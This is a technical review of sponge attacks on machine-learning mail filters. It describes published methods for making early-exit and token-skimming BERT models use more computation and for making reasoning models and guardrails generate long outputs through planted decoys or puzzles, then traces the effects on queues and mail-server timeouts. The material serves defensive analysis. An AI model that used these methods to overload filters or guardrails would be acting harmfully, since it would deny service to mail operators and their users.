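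An attacker therefore needs almost no skill to slow such a classifier. Anyone can send random strings without access to the model, timing measurements or knowledge of machine learning, so keeping the model secret offers little protection. However, the attack also achieves little, since even an expert could slow the classifier only slightly more than a beginner could.

Knowing the target model matters far more when attacking translation models. Shumailov and colleagues evolved strings on one English–German model and then tried them on three other translation models. On a GPU, the original model took 43 times as long to process the strings as ordinary text, while the others took only 1.6 to 3.3 times as long.

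Gu and colleagues point out that most studies of this kind search for inputs that use a lot of compute without proving that they have found the worst one. For a fixed-depth classifier, the worst case can be calculated from the formula for compute. It is hardly higher than for random text, and the searches also found hardly any increase.

### Activation sparsity

In the same experiment, Shumailov and colleagues tested the other source of variation, the number of zeros inside a network, on image models. Many of these models turn negative values into zeros, which a specialised chip can skip. The researchers searched for images that produce fewer zeros, and these images raised a simulated chip's energy use by 1 to 3% over ordinary photographs. On a GPU, the differences were too small to observe reliably. On a CPU, sponge images used about 1.5% more energy with one small model, and the researchers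 needed at least 100 measurements of each kind of image to detect the difference.

Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, rebuilt both of the original image attacks and worked out why they succeed. The attacks tend to produce areas of uniform colour, where the model's intermediate values cluster tightly around zero. The model's next step rescales these values and often pushes the whole cluster just above zero, so fewer values become zeros.

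Müller and Quiring found that instead of searching for attack images, they could draw nearly uniform ones at random. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, such images left 71% of the values non-zero, compared with 67% for the original attacks and 59% for ordinary photographs. Across all the models, their versions of the original attacks produced densities (shares of non-zero values) within 0.04 of the published ones on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because they measured density, their results confirm the effect on the zeros but not the effect on energy or time.

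BERT produces few exact zeros, so the effect should hardly matter for a text filter built on it. Even the full increase of 1 to 3% would be too small to delay mail noticeably.

### How far the results can be repeated

Shumailov and colleagues released their code, their simulator and the sponge examples they found, but they warn that the results vary greatly with the hardware and even with the weather. In some tests, energy and time differed by up to a factor of ten between two similarly configured servers. Temperature is one cause. A GPU speeds up under load, gets hot and then slows down to cool off, so a measurement depends on the card's recent workload. In one set of tests, the researchers processed about 30,000 inputs before the temperature settled.

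On CoLA, 30-character sponge text used 28% more energy than ordinary text but took 18% less time. Extra tokens can't reduce the work, so either the card ran faster or the timing was off. A slowdown of 27% is not much larger than this discrepancy. The slowdown is more credible because it was similar on MNLI and random text slowed both tasks by nearly as much, but its exact size could easily differ on another machine.

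The measured slowdown also depends on the baseline. The paper gives two sets of results for the same English–German translator on the same type of card, with a slowdown of 24 times in one and 43 times in the other. The sponge examples took similar times, 2.1 and 2.4 seconds. Most of the difference comes from the ordinary sentences, which took 0.09 seconds in the first set and 0.056 seconds in the second.

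There is little other evidence to compare with the RoBERTa results. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists the published attacks by type of model. Apart from the original experiment, every language attack in its table targets an early-exit model, a translator or a speech recogniser. The more recent speed tests of ModernBERT and similar encoders measured how running time grows with length, but not how the models respond to hostile text.

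The original tests also stopped at 50 characters and processed one input at a time, so they did not measure how long a GPU takes when hostile text fills a classifier's 512-token window, or how that text affects ordinary messages in the same batch. The 4.3-fold difference at 500 characters comes from counting operations, and the slowdown on a given machine may be smaller.

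## Laboratory tests on models that vary their own computation

RoBERTa ran every layer on every token in those tests, but much mail can be classified with fewer layers. A crude lottery scam may be recognisable after two or three, and a filter that stops there can screen more messages on the same hardware. In *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, a 2023 conference talk, Coalson said that stopping early cuts computation by a factor of two to three with no loss of accuracy. That figure is an average over ordinary text, but an attacker can write text on which the model saves little or no computation.

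### Stopping early and dropping tokens

An early-exit model has a small classifier after every layer instead of only after the last. Each classifier scores the possible labels, and a rule determines whether the model stops there. DeeBERT uses a confidence rule and stops once a classifier gives nearly all the probability to one label. PABEE uses a patience rule and stops once a set number of consecutive classifiers, such as six, predict the same label. PastFuture combines the predictions made so far with estimates of what the later classifiers would predict.

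Token skimming runs all the layers but drops unimportant tokens along the way, so later layers process fewer. In Transkimmer, a small network in each layer selects the tokens to keep. This reduces the number of operations by a factor of about 2.8 on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests.

A length cap limits how many tokens enter the model, but not how many layers they pass through or how many of them the model keeps from layer to layer. With BERT-base's dimensions, a 512-token message that exits after two layers takes about 8 billion multiply-adds, while one that goes through all twelve takes 48.3 billion. *A Panda?* (2020), an earlier study of early exit in image models, also makes the point that such a model saves no computation on the worst-case input.

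The effects of length and depth multiply. A fixed-depth filter does 8.8 times as much work on a full window as on a 64-token reply. If ordinary mail exits after four layers on average, and a hostile message fills the window and never exits early, the factor rises to 26. The increase comes entirely from the ordinary mail, which takes a third as much computation as it would in a fixed-depth filter. An operator who bought hardware for that lower average has less capacity to spare.

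### Attacks on early exit

Three studies from 2023 used similar methods to attack early exit in BERT and related models. Each attack started with an ordinary text, found the words that most affected the exit layer, and changed some of them so that the intermediate classifiers' confidence stayed low or their predictions conflicted.

In *SlowBERT*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) deleted each word of an input in turn to see how the exit layer changed. Starting with the most influential word, they tried small edits, such as a dropped letter, a zero in place of an "o" or a similar word, and kept whichever delayed the exit most. They attacked twelve-layer versions of BERT and of ALBERT, a variant with about a ninth as many parameters. The two tasks were labelling film reviews as positive or negative and judging whether two news sentences had the same meaning.

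With a confidence threshold of 0.9, ALBERT normally stopped processing film reviews after an average of 1.89 layers. The attack raised the average to 8.97, which is 4.7 times as many, although the paper gives 4.57 as its worst case. The attack could add less computation to BERT on the news sentences, because BERT normally ran an average of 9.02 of its 12 layers with a threshold of 0.95. The attack made it run all 12 on every text, an increase of only a third.

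In a second version of the attack, the attackers could no longer see where the model stopped and could only time it. Zhang and colleagues sent the model many texts and sorted the response times into clusters. The best fit had twelve clusters, one for each layer, so an attacker could identify the exit layer from the response time with at least 85% accuracy. The attack then worked almost as well, taking ALBERT to layer 8.76 with about 72 queries per review. A mail sender can seldom time the model separately from the rest of the mail system, and the method also relies on the model's output probabilities, which a mail server does not need to return.

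In *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (2023), Chen, Chen and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model. Their attack, SAME, uses gradients, which show how changing a word would alter each classifier's output. It defeats a confidence rule by pushing the classifiers towards equal probabilities, and a patience rule by pushing each classifier to disagree with the one before. The attack gives the most weight to layers that the text has not yet reached.

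Although SAME could change at most 10% of the words, it removed about 80% of the speed-up on average across eight tasks. On film reviews, DeeBERT normally ran 3.06 times as fast as the full model, measured by the number of layers used, but only 1.19 times as fast under attack. In one example, the only edit changed "but" to "bujt". The review's verdict depended on that word, and without it the early classifiers could not produce a clear answer.

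Attacks meant to make a classifier give the wrong label were much less effective at slowing models down. Chen and colleagues tried five, and some made the models faster. One tripled the speed of a RoBERTa model that detects duplicate questions. A likely reason is that these attacks make the model confident in the wrong label, so it stops early. Varma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding, Uncovering, and Mitigating the Causes of Inference Slowdown for Language Models*, observed the opposite side effect. Gu and colleagues report that such attacks also slowed early-exit BERT, and the study traced slowdown to confidence that rises and falls from layer to layer. A spammer's usual tricks for evading a filter may therefore slow it down or speed it up.

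Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023), in the paper behind the talk, tested DeeBERT, PABEE and PastFuture with an attack called WAFFLE, which replaces words with near-synonyms. They scored each model's "efficacy", which is close to 1 if most texts exit at an early layer and close to 0 if hardly any do. On the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, WAFFLE cut the score from 0.35 to 0.10 for DeeBERT, from 0.31 to 0.06 for PABEE and from 0.50 to 0.07 for PastFuture. The researchers conclude that more complex exit rules are more vulnerable. On this task, however, all three models lost most of their efficacy, and PastFuture's score fell the most largely because it started highest.

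Attackers without access to the model did less damage. Coalson and colleagues wrote hostile texts against one PastFuture model and tried them on another that differed only in its random starting point. The second model's efficacy halved, from 0.50 to 0.25. Texts written against a BERT model barely reduced ALBERT's efficacy, from 0.22 to 0.21. Chen and colleagues saw more transfer. Their texts written for one model removed 10% to 55% of another's speed-up.

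An attacker who can't train a substitute model could look for a universal trigger, a word that slows the model when added to any text. Coalson and colleagues tested 1,000 random words from BERT's vocabulary by putting each in front of film reviews. The most effective was "unable", which reduced efficacy by 9%, or by 18% when repeated three times. A sender could add it to every message without feedback from the filter, but it would slow the filter only slightly.

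Bad grammar seems to explain much of the slowdown. Of 100 hostile texts the researchers examined, 84 had a verb that did not match its subject, and 31 had a changed name. The model used all twelve layers to process "I'll task on it if me can", but stopped after seven for the original sentence. The share of words changed made no difference. Honest mail with poor grammar may also use more layers, so an operator should measure the saving from early exits on real mail, not on edited text.

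None of the three studies used email, and their texts were mostly a sentence or two long. They also required the hostile text to stay close to an original, whereas someone who only wants to slow a mail filter can write anything, including text that is naturally hard to classify. Even without an attack, DeeBERT ran at least eleven of its twelve layers on 28% of the question-and-sentence pairs in one of Chen and colleagues' tests. A blind attacker could send a variety of vague or garbled messages and expect some of them to go through most of a model's layers.

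### Attacks on token skimming

*No-Skim* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to Transkimmer, changing one to five words so that the model would keep more tokens. On film reviews, BERT normally kept 46% of the tokens, averaged over its layers. After an attacker with full access changed five words, it kept 67%, or 1.5 times as many. In the other three combinations of model and task, the share rose by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. An attacker who could only measure the running time per token did nearly as well, raising BERT's share on film reviews to 62%.

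The results fit a total of about 145% of the normal computation, an increase of about 45%, although the paper's summary describes the increase as "over 145%". The survey by Gu and colleagues gives a higher figure, two to three times the normal number of operations. The test texts had at most 64 tokens, and at that length comparing tokens is a tiny part of the work, so the number of operations rises almost in proportion to the number of tokens kept. These models would have to keep nearly every token to do two or three times as much work, so the survey's figure is closer to the theoretical maximum than to the measured result.

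The edits also lowered BERT's accuracy, from 90% to 75% on film reviews and from 85% to 39% on pairs of news sentences. SlowBERT similarly reduced ALBERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90% to 64%. A message that slows an adaptive filter may therefore also be more likely to get past it.

### The full model as the ceiling

All of these attacks make the model do computation it would otherwise skip. At worst, every token goes through every layer, and the model does the work of an ordinary BERT plus that of the extra classifiers. In the model that SlowBERT attacked, each extra classifier was a single linear layer. With BERT-base's width and two labels, twelve such classifiers add about 18,000 multiplications to a pass that takes up to 48.3 billion. Other designs add somewhat more, so a fully slowed model can take slightly longer than one built without exits.

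The table compares the measured increases with the largest possible ones and ignores that small overhead. The layer counts for SAME follow from its speed-ups, and those for WAFFLE are estimates based on its efficacy scores.

| Attack | Model and task | Normal | Under attack | Increase | Largest possible |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SlowBERT | ALBERT, film reviews | 1.89 layers | 8.97 layers | 4.7× | 6.3× |
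| SlowBERT | BERT, news sentences | 9.02 layers | 12.0 layers | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| SAME | DeeBERT, film reviews | 3.9 layers | 10.1 layers | 2.6× | 3.1× |
| WAFFLE | PastFuture, questions | 6.5 layers | 11.7 layers | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| No-Skim | BERT, film reviews | 46% of tokens | 67% of tokens | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| No-Skim | RoBERTa, film reviews | 34% of tokens | 49% of tokens | 1.4× | 2.9× |

Gu and colleagues say that SAME slows models by up to 5 times. But in Chen and colleagues' main results, the models ran at most 3.56 times as fast as their full-depth versions when not under attack, so an attack could have slowed them by at most about that factor.

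An operator can make the filter safe from these attacks by buying enough hardware to run every message at full depth. Early exit then saves energy but does not reduce the hardware needed. Another option is distillation, which trains a smaller fixed-depth model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model saves the same share of the work whatever the sender writes.

Researchers have since turned mostly to other kinds of model. Gu and colleagues' 2026 survey covers far more attacks on chatbots, image-reading models and AI agents than on early-exit models, though it includes SPLAT, a newer early-exit attack that works without access to the model's internals. Work on defences has also spread to other models, and *MOAT* (2026) proposes randomised transformations to protect image models that drop tokens.

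### Does retraining help?

The standard defence against hostile inputs is adversarial training, in which developers generate attack texts, label them correctly and train the model on them. Two studies tried this on early-exit models and got different results.

Coalson and colleagues found that adversarial training removed almost all of the saving from stopping early. They trained PABEE models on film reviews and on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and attacked a fifth of the texts in each training batch. With patience still set to six, the retrained models stayed accurate on ordinary text but almost never stopped early, so the attack could no longer slow them. Their efficacy was 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the undefended model on film reviews.

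The researchers then lowered the patience to two so that the models would stop sooner. Three of the four still ran nearly all their layers. The fourth stopped early, but its accuracy on a yes-or-no task was 53%, little better than guessing.

Chen and colleagues partly restored the models' speed under attack by retraining them. They made an attack text for every training example and retrained the models on an equal mix of attack texts and originals. They then reset each exit rule so that ordinary text ran as fast as before. When the training texts came from TextFooler, an attack designed to cause errors, the average speed-up under attack rose from 1.18 to 1.58, compared with 2.25 on ordinary text. The comparison does not include the retrained models' accuracy.

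Part of the disagreement probably comes from the exit rule. Retraining changes how confident the intermediate classifiers are and how often they agree, so the model may seldom stop early under a rule chosen beforehand. Coalson and colleagues tried only two settings, while Chen and colleagues adjusted the rule for every model. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues restored the speed of a PABEE model with ALBERT on RTE, where Coalson and colleagues had failed. The two groups also trained on different attack texts, in different proportions.

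Accuracy may explain much of the rest. Any model can stop early if its developers accept more mistakes, as the model with 53% accuracy did. Chen and colleagues' retrained models may also have become less accurate. If so, adversarial training can keep a model fast under attack, but the operator gives up either accuracy or speed on ordinary mail. To test this, someone would have to train the same model with each method and report its accuracy, its speed on ordinary mail and its speed under attack.

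Even a modest loss of accuracy would be serious for a mail filter. If its accuracy fell from 98% to 90%, it would mislabel five times as many messages.

Coalson and colleagues had better results from cleaning the text before classifying it. They gave ChatGPT 100 hostile texts, 50 from each of two tasks, and asked it to fix them. PastFuture's average exit layer then fell from 11.5 to 7.5 on one task and from 9.6 to 7.1 on the other, and its accuracy rose by 12 and 24 points. Corrections from Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, barely changed the exit layer.

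This shows that rewriting can remove the attack, but it is hardly practical for a mail server. ChatGPT writes its corrections token by token and uses far more computation than the classifier it would protect. Since the operator can't tell in advance which messages are hostile, ChatGPT would have to rewrite all of them.

### Filters that generate text

Some operators may use a generative model as the filter by asking it for a verdict on each message. A model limited to answering "spam" or "not spam" needs few passes, although each pass through a large model takes much more computation than one through BERT. But reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of steps depends on the message, so the sender influences the length of the output as well as the input.

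Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *OverThink*. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the attack plants decoy problems in public text that a reasoning model consults while answering a user's question. The model spends many tokens on the decoys but still answers appropriately, so the user may notice only the delay. Decoys written to work in any context produced an overhead of up to 46 times, and decoys tailored to the context up to 7.8 times.

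A mail sender wouldn't need to plant the text anywhere, because the filter has to read the message. The sender could add a logic puzzle and hide it from the recipient, much as some phishing mail hides instructions for AI models. *OverThink* concerns models that answer questions, so its factor of 46 does not measure the effect on mail filtering.

Guardrails, which are models that screen text for another AI system, are a closer comparison to mail filters. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called *From Shield to Target*, which draws guardrails into long loops of reasoning. It made the guardrails produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens and increased the delay by up to 148 times. Other attacks, such as ReasoningBomb, use the prompt itself to cause long reasoning.

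The maximum increase in computation for a generative filter depends on its output limit. If a filter normally writes 200 tokens and may write up to 8,000, a hostile message can make it write 40 times as much. Developers often set generous limits. Gu and colleagues cite a survey of 1,455 public translation models in which 1,370 allowed between 500 and 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. The maximum increase is much lower for a twelve-layer early-exit classifier. Even if every ordinary message exited after the first layer, a hostile message of the same length could take only about twelve times as much computation.

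A lower output limit reduces the generative filter's exposure to sponge attacks, but it may also cut off the model's reasoning on a difficult legitimate message before it reaches a verdict. The filter must then deliver or withhold the message without a verdict.

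## From slow messages to lost throughput

An extra 40 milliseconds makes no practical difference to the delivery of one email. But all messages share the filter, so a slow one delays those queued behind it, and enough slow messages can use up the filter's capacity.

### Utilisation and waiting time

A filter's utilisation is the share of time it spends working. It equals the number of messages arriving per second multiplied by the average time each takes to classify. If 100 messages arrive per second and each takes 5 milliseconds, the filter works half the time.

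Because mail arrives irregularly, queues form even when the filter has spare capacity on average. After a burst, the queue shrinks only as fast as that spare capacity allows. At 50% utilisation the queue soon clears, but at 95% the filter spends nearly all its time on new arrivals, so the next burst often comes before the queue has cleared.

In the simplest standard model of a queue, messages arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random. The average wait before classification is then

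W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average time to classify one message and ρ (rho) is the utilisation. If S is 5 ms, the wait is 5 ms at 50% utilisation, 45 ms at 90%, 95 ms at 95% and 495 ms at 99%. The term 1 − ρ is the filter's spare capacity, so near full load each halving of the spare capacity roughly doubles the wait. At 100% the formula gives no finite answer, because the queue tends to keep growing for as long as the load lasts.

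Suppose a short message takes 5 ms to classify and one that fills the window takes 44 ms, in line with the 8.8-fold difference in computation. A filter that receives only short messages can classify 200 per second. If 10% of the messages fill the window, the average time rises to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 44 = 8.9 ms, and capacity falls to about 112 messages per second. The long messages take up 4.4 of those 8.9 ms, about half the machine's time.

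At 100 messages per second, this filter still keeps up, but its utilisation rises from 50% to 89%. According to the formula, the average wait rises from 5 ms to 72 ms, although the average classification time less than doubles. If the times are exactly 5 and 44 ms, a more precise formula (Pollaczek–Khinchine) gives an increase from 2.5 ms to 98 ms. The wait is longer because some messages arrive just after the filter has started on a long one.

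Nobody would notice a 98 ms delay to an email, but a queue builds when work arrives faster than the filter can do it. At 150 messages per second, 15 of them long, the filter receives 1.3 seconds of work every second. After ten minutes, the queue holds about 22,600 messages, and a new message waits more than three minutes. If the long messages then stop and the other 135 per second continue, the filter needs another ten minutes to clear the queue.

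An attacker can also add long messages to the normal traffic. If a filter is handling 100 short messages per second, the attacker can use up its spare capacity with just over 11 long messages per second, but would need 100 short ones to do the same. If the filter is handling 160 short messages per second, five long ones per second are enough.

Fang and Zhao (2020), in *TurboTransformers*, measured how delay rises with load on a real text classifier. They ran a BERT service on a consumer graphics card and sent it texts of 5 to 500 tokens at random intervals. When the service handled one text at a time, the average delay was 8 ms at 60 texts per second, 25 ms at 98 and 33 ms at 120, the highest rate it could sustain. At higher rates, texts accumulated and the delay grew without limit.

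*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attack on a queue, using processing times measured on a data-centre GPU. A small model on the user's device classifies easy images and sends doubtful ones to a larger model on a shared server. The attackers altered their images so that nearly all went to the server. This roughly doubled the server work per attacking request without adding any requests.

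As the attackers' share of the traffic grew from zero to half, the server's utilisation rose from 63% to 100%. Other users' 99th-percentile delay, which only 1% of their requests exceeded, rose from 165 ms to 1,738 ms. It then levelled off because the simulated server held at most 64 requests and rejected the rest. Processing 64 requests at 27.4 ms each takes 1.75 seconds, which is close to the observed plateau.

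The attack increased the delay about tenfold when requests arrived at random, and between 2.3 and 12.8 times across four arrival patterns. The delay under attack was about the same in all four, but the ratio varied because bursts had already caused long delays without an attack. Mail is often bursty, for instance when a mailing list sends to many people at once. The test used images, but a queue behaves the same way whatever the model classifies, so long as the processing times and arrivals are similar.

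### Padding in batches

A GPU filter usually processes messages in batches so that they share the fixed overhead of each pass. Fang and Zhao found that this overhead left a V100, a data-centre GPU, idle 81% of the time while it ran BERT on one 40-token text.

Padding can cancel this saving, because the model also processes the blank tokens added to bring every message up to the length of the longest. Suppose a batch of 32 contains 31 messages of 64 tokens and one of 512. A model with BERT-base's dimensions needs 219 billion multiply-adds to process the messages at their own lengths, but 1,546 billion, about seven times as many, if they are all padded to 512 tokens.

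The attacker doesn't need to know how the filter forms its batches. If 10% of the mail fills the window, about 97% of random batches of 32 contain at least one such message. At 1%, about 28% do. The table shows the average work per message, compared with a filter that receives only 64-token messages.

| Share of 512-token mail | Batches with at least one | Work without padding | Work with padding |
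|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 3% | 1.01× | 1.2× |
| 1% | 28% | 1.1× | 3.1× |
| 10% | 97% | 1.8× | 8.5× |

With padding, an attacker adds more work by making 1% of mail long than by making 10% long without padding. However, the table covers only the case where all other mail is short. If one legitimate message in ten fills the window, as newsletters and long threads may, nearly every batch already runs at 512 tokens and an attacker can add little. Fang and Zhao also describe software that pads every text to a fixed maximum. Longer messages can't slow a filter built that way, but only because it already does the maximum work for every text.

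### Sorting, unpadding and separate queues

A filter can reduce padding by batching messages of similar length. Fang and Zhao wrote a scheduler that first measures how long the model takes for different lengths and batch sizes. It then sorts the waiting texts by length and divides them into batches that minimise the total time. For five texts of 17, 18, 52, 63 and 77 tokens, a single batch was slower than running each text separately. The best division, into three batches, increased throughput by 35%.

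They compared the scheduler with processing texts one at a time and with putting all the waiting texts, up to 20, into one batch. The table gives the maximum number of texts processed per second. The tests in the second row used faster arithmetic, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Text length | One at a time | One mixed batch | Batches by length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2–100 tokens | 237 | 323 | 402 |
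| 5–500 tokens | 120 | 98 | 144 |

Mixed batches helped when all the texts were fairly short, but they were worse than no batching when the lengths varied widely. Sorting was the fastest method in both tests, although it can delay long texts. At 323 short texts per second, the longest delay was 40 ms with sorting and 27 ms with mixed batches. The texts were random, but an attacker who sends long messages creates the same mixture of lengths.

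A more thorough remedy is unpadding, which means removing the blank tokens. *ByteTransformer* (Zhai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) did this throughout BERT and also optimised other steps. On texts of varying length, its version ran 46% to 138% faster than four other systems, including TurboTransformers. ModernBERT removes the padding once, before the first layer, whereas some earlier methods removed and restored it repeatedly between layers. Warner and colleagues found ModernBERT's approach 10 to 20% faster than other unpadding methods.

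Operators can sometimes get this benefit without changing models. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes FlashDeBERTa, free software that supports unpadded batches for DeBERTa, another family of encoders common in classification. It loads existing DeBERTa models unchanged. At 4,096 tokens, it was ten times as fast as the original software and used 93% less memory.

Even with unpadding, a filter that receives 10% long mail does 1.8 times as much work per message as it would with short mail alone.

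A separate queue for long messages can limit how much of the machine's time they take up. If the filter in the earlier example reserves a fifth of its time for them, it can classify 4.5 long messages and 160 short ones per second. An attacker who sends more long messages then delays only other long mail, including legitimate newsletters and reports.

Operators can also separate mail by sender, but this can delay honest senders who don't get priority. In *GateDrain*, Gu and colleagues simulated a flood of hostile requests and gave priority to users who had logged in. The 99th-percentile delay for those users fell from 1,738 ms to 77 ms. For all honest users together, it rose to 5,262 ms, three times as long as with no defence, because those who had not logged in waited behind everyone else.

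A limit on each sender reduced the delay for logged-in users to 252 ms when the attacker used 25 identities. When the attacker spread the same load over 250 identities, the delay was 1,730 ms, almost as long as without the limit. The most effective combination used priority, limits on each sender, reserved queue space and an overall limit on requests from users who had not logged in. It reduced the delay for all honest users to 85 ms, but the server rejected 52% of the requests from honest users who had not logged in.

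In that system, the user still received the small model's answer after a rejection. A mail filter with only one model has no such fallback. Its operator could give priority to established correspondents, but then legitimate mail from new senders would wait behind theirs or be rejected under an overall limit.

### A reasoning model under mixed traffic

The most direct simulation of a slowed language-model server uses a model that generates text. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short puzzles that make reasoning models generate thousands of tokens before they answer. They then simulated a server that handled requests one at a time, in order of arrival, using all eight of its A100 GPUs for each. The ordinary traffic was short factual questions, and the researchers replaced up to 10% of them with puzzles. The table shows the effect under different limits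 on response length.

| Response limit (tokens) | Compute time taken by 1% puzzles | Compute time taken by 10% puzzles | Fall in ordinary throughput at 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,096 | 3.3% | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,192 | 6.3% | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,384 | 11.0% | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,768 | 20.7% | 64.3% | 49.8% |

At the highest limit, 10% malicious traffic took 64.3% of the compute time and cut ordinary throughput from 8.52 to 4.28 requests per minute. These results do not quite agree, because a 64.3% share should have left ordinary requests with about 36% of their former throughput, not half. The simulation used only 100 ordinary questions and ten puzzles, so the puzzles may have replaced some unusually slow questions. Real servers usually generate several responses at once, which would change the figures.

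Judging by the shares, a puzzle took about 16 times as long as an ordinary question at the highest limit and 3.4 times as long at the lowest. The 8.8-fold difference in the mail example falls within this range, and at 10% of the traffic, long messages take up a similar share of the machine's time. But a reasoning model is easier to overload because its requests take much longer. The simulated server needed about seven seconds for an ordinary question. Under the 10% attack, it received only about one puzzle every two minutes, whereas the attacker in the mail example has to send about 11 long messages every second.

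A limit on input length doesn't stop the puzzles. The shortest set of puzzles averaged 59 tokens, yet the models generated about 17,000 tokens in response. A fixed-depth classifier does nearly the same work on any two 59-token messages, so an attacker has to send more text to make it do more work.

Limiting the response helps, but it can cut off legitimate reasoning. A classifier's length cap can also remove useful text, but the model still labels the part it reads.

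### From a slow model to a failed mail system

Classification is only one step in handling a message. If the model normally takes a fraction *f* of the total time and an attack makes it *A* times slower, the whole process takes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long, according to a survey by Gu and colleagues. One attack on a driving system's cameras made object tracking 454 times slower, but the whole process only 28 times slower.

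The difference can be larger for mail. Suppose a message takes 500 ms to handle, mostly spent waiting for lookups on other servers, and the model takes 5 ms of that. Slowing the model by a factor of 8.8 lengthens the total by less than 8%. The filter can still lose capacity, because a server can wait for hundreds of lookups at once, while the model may handle only one batch at a time. The model can therefore be the bottleneck even if it accounts for only 1% of each message's delay.

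An attack on a single message succeeds only if it adds more time than the slack, which is the time left before a deadline. With a 30-second deadline, the model in this example would have to become about 5,900 times slower, far more than a full window can cause. On an old processor where the model takes 800 ms of a one-second total, an 8.8-fold slowdown brings the total to 7.2 seconds, which misses a five-second deadline but not a 30-second one. On a fast machine, a queue is therefore much more likely to cause timeouts than a single message, and the most important slack is spare capacity at the busiest time of day.

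Existing caps limit the delay but may cause a different failure. BERT's 512-token window limits the time for one pass, so the filter may not process the end of a message. A limit on the queue's length keeps waits short by turning mail away once the queue is full. The survey describes an attack called AESOP on a system of several models, in which defences such as batching and limited buffers led to either a collapse in throughput or the loss of 96.7% of the data.

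Delays can also accumulate. The driving system's tracker carries false objects over from one camera frame to the next, so the attack increased the number of objects it was following from about 20 to 1,678. A mail classifier keeps nothing from one message to the next, so a long message can delay later ones only by lengthening the queue or by causing messages to be refused and sent again. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the backlog and the recovery time, which an average classification time would not reveal.

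One filter may screen mail for thousands of mailboxes, so messages sent to a single address can delay everyone's mail. If the filter shares a GPU with other services, the messages can slow those too. The survey therefore recommends measuring the delay to ordinary users' requests, not the attacker's. For a mail operator, that means timing ordinary short messages from arrival to verdict, including their time in the queue.

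The harm depends on what the system does with a late result. In the driving example, Gu and colleagues note that a car programmed to stop safely would lose service instead of crashing. Most email can wait several minutes, but a login code may expire before it arrives. If the mail server stops waiting for the filter, it may deliver the message unfiltered or refuse it, depending on its software and settings.

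## What mail servers do when the filter is late

When a filter runs before the receiving server accepts a message, the sending server keeps the connection open while it waits. Settings on both servers limit this wait, and another setting determines what happens to the message if the filter exceeds its time limit.

### How long the sender waits

Under RFC 5321, the SMTP standard by Klensin, a sender should wait at least 5 minutes for the server's greeting, 5 for the reply to each MAIL or RCPT command, 2 for permission to transmit the message and 10 for the reply after the message ends. The last wait is the longest because the receiving server typically processes the message at that point. The wait for the greeting is needed because many servers accept a connection but delay the greeting until they can handle more mail. The July 2025 draft of the standard's successor, also by Klensin, keeps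 all these times.

Postini was a mail-filtering service that passed messages on to its customers' servers while the sender waited. Gutekunst (2010), in *Re: Processing after the end of DATA*, reported that most senders gave up well before 10 minutes. Five minutes was common, and a few waited only 30 seconds. A reply in the same discussion put the average wait at 3 to 5 minutes in the cases that had caused problems. These are engineers' recollections from 2010, and today's senders may behave differently.

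A sender that disconnects early has no confirmation that the server accepted the message, so it sends the message again. If the filter then finishes and the server delivers the first copy, the recipient gets two copies. Gutekunst called duplicates a "staggering huge problem" at Postini. Postini computed a fingerprint of every message and stored it whenever a customer's server had accepted the message but the sender had not received the reply. If the same message came again, Postini silently discarded it. Customers noticed at once when the fingerprint database broke.

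Mail servers were sending late replies before spam filtering existed. *Re: Abort data transfer?* (2009), a mailing-list post, quotes an earlier standards document, RFC 1047, on servers that delayed their final reply while they expanded a mailing list. Klensin's standard requires servers to keep this delay as short as they can.

### The limits on the receiving side

Postfix gives a milter 30 seconds to accept a connection, 30 seconds to respond to an SMTP command and 300 seconds to respond to message content. A classifier needs the text, so the 300-second limit is the one that usually matters. A sender should wait 10 minutes, which leaves Postfix time to reply. But Postfix calls its milters one after another, so two that each take nearly 300 seconds can use up nearly all of that time. The documentation warns that if operators raise the limits too far, senders may hang up and mail may arrive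 more than once.

The filter usually has its own, shorter limit. The configuration file that came with Rspamd, an open-source spam filter, set a limit of 8 seconds for processing one message (Stakhov, 2018, *commit d3d19ad*). When Rspamd acts as a milter, it has a separate limit of 60 seconds, set in *worker-proxy.inc*, which Stakhov (2022) halved from 120 in *commit a2392d5*. According to a comment in that file, Rspamd may process messages for much longer than 8 seconds if the milter limit is higher, as it is by default. The Rspamd plugin for Haraka, another mail server, waits 29 seconds for a verdict.

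SpamAssassin, an older filter that also scores messages with many rules, has a client program that passes each message to a scanning service. The client waits up to 600 seconds for the result, according to its manual, *spamc*. Many servers run SpamAssassin through Amavis, a program that coordinates several scanners. In 2011, Amavis had a time limit of about 300 seconds. That year, in *High CPU usage (need help)*, Martinec (2011) told an operator who wanted a one-minute limit to set it to 50 seconds.

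| Program that waits | Waits for | Limit | If the limit expires |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Sending server | Reply after the end of the message | at least 600 s | Hangs up and sends again later |
| SpamAssassin's client | Scan result | 600 s | Returns the message unscanned |
| Postfix | Milter's response to content | 300 s | Replies with a temporary failure |
| Rspamd | All its checks | 8 s | Uses the results so far, or defers the message |

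The outcome depends on which limit expires first. If a milter uses SpamAssassin's client, which passes mail through unscanned after 600 seconds, Postfix stops waiting before that happens, at 300 seconds, and tells the sender to try again. With Rspamd, the filter's limit expires first. If Rspamd returns "no action" after 8 seconds, Postfix receives what looks like an ordinary verdict and delivers the message. An operator who has checked only that Postfix replies with a temporary failure may wrongly believe that the system fails closed.

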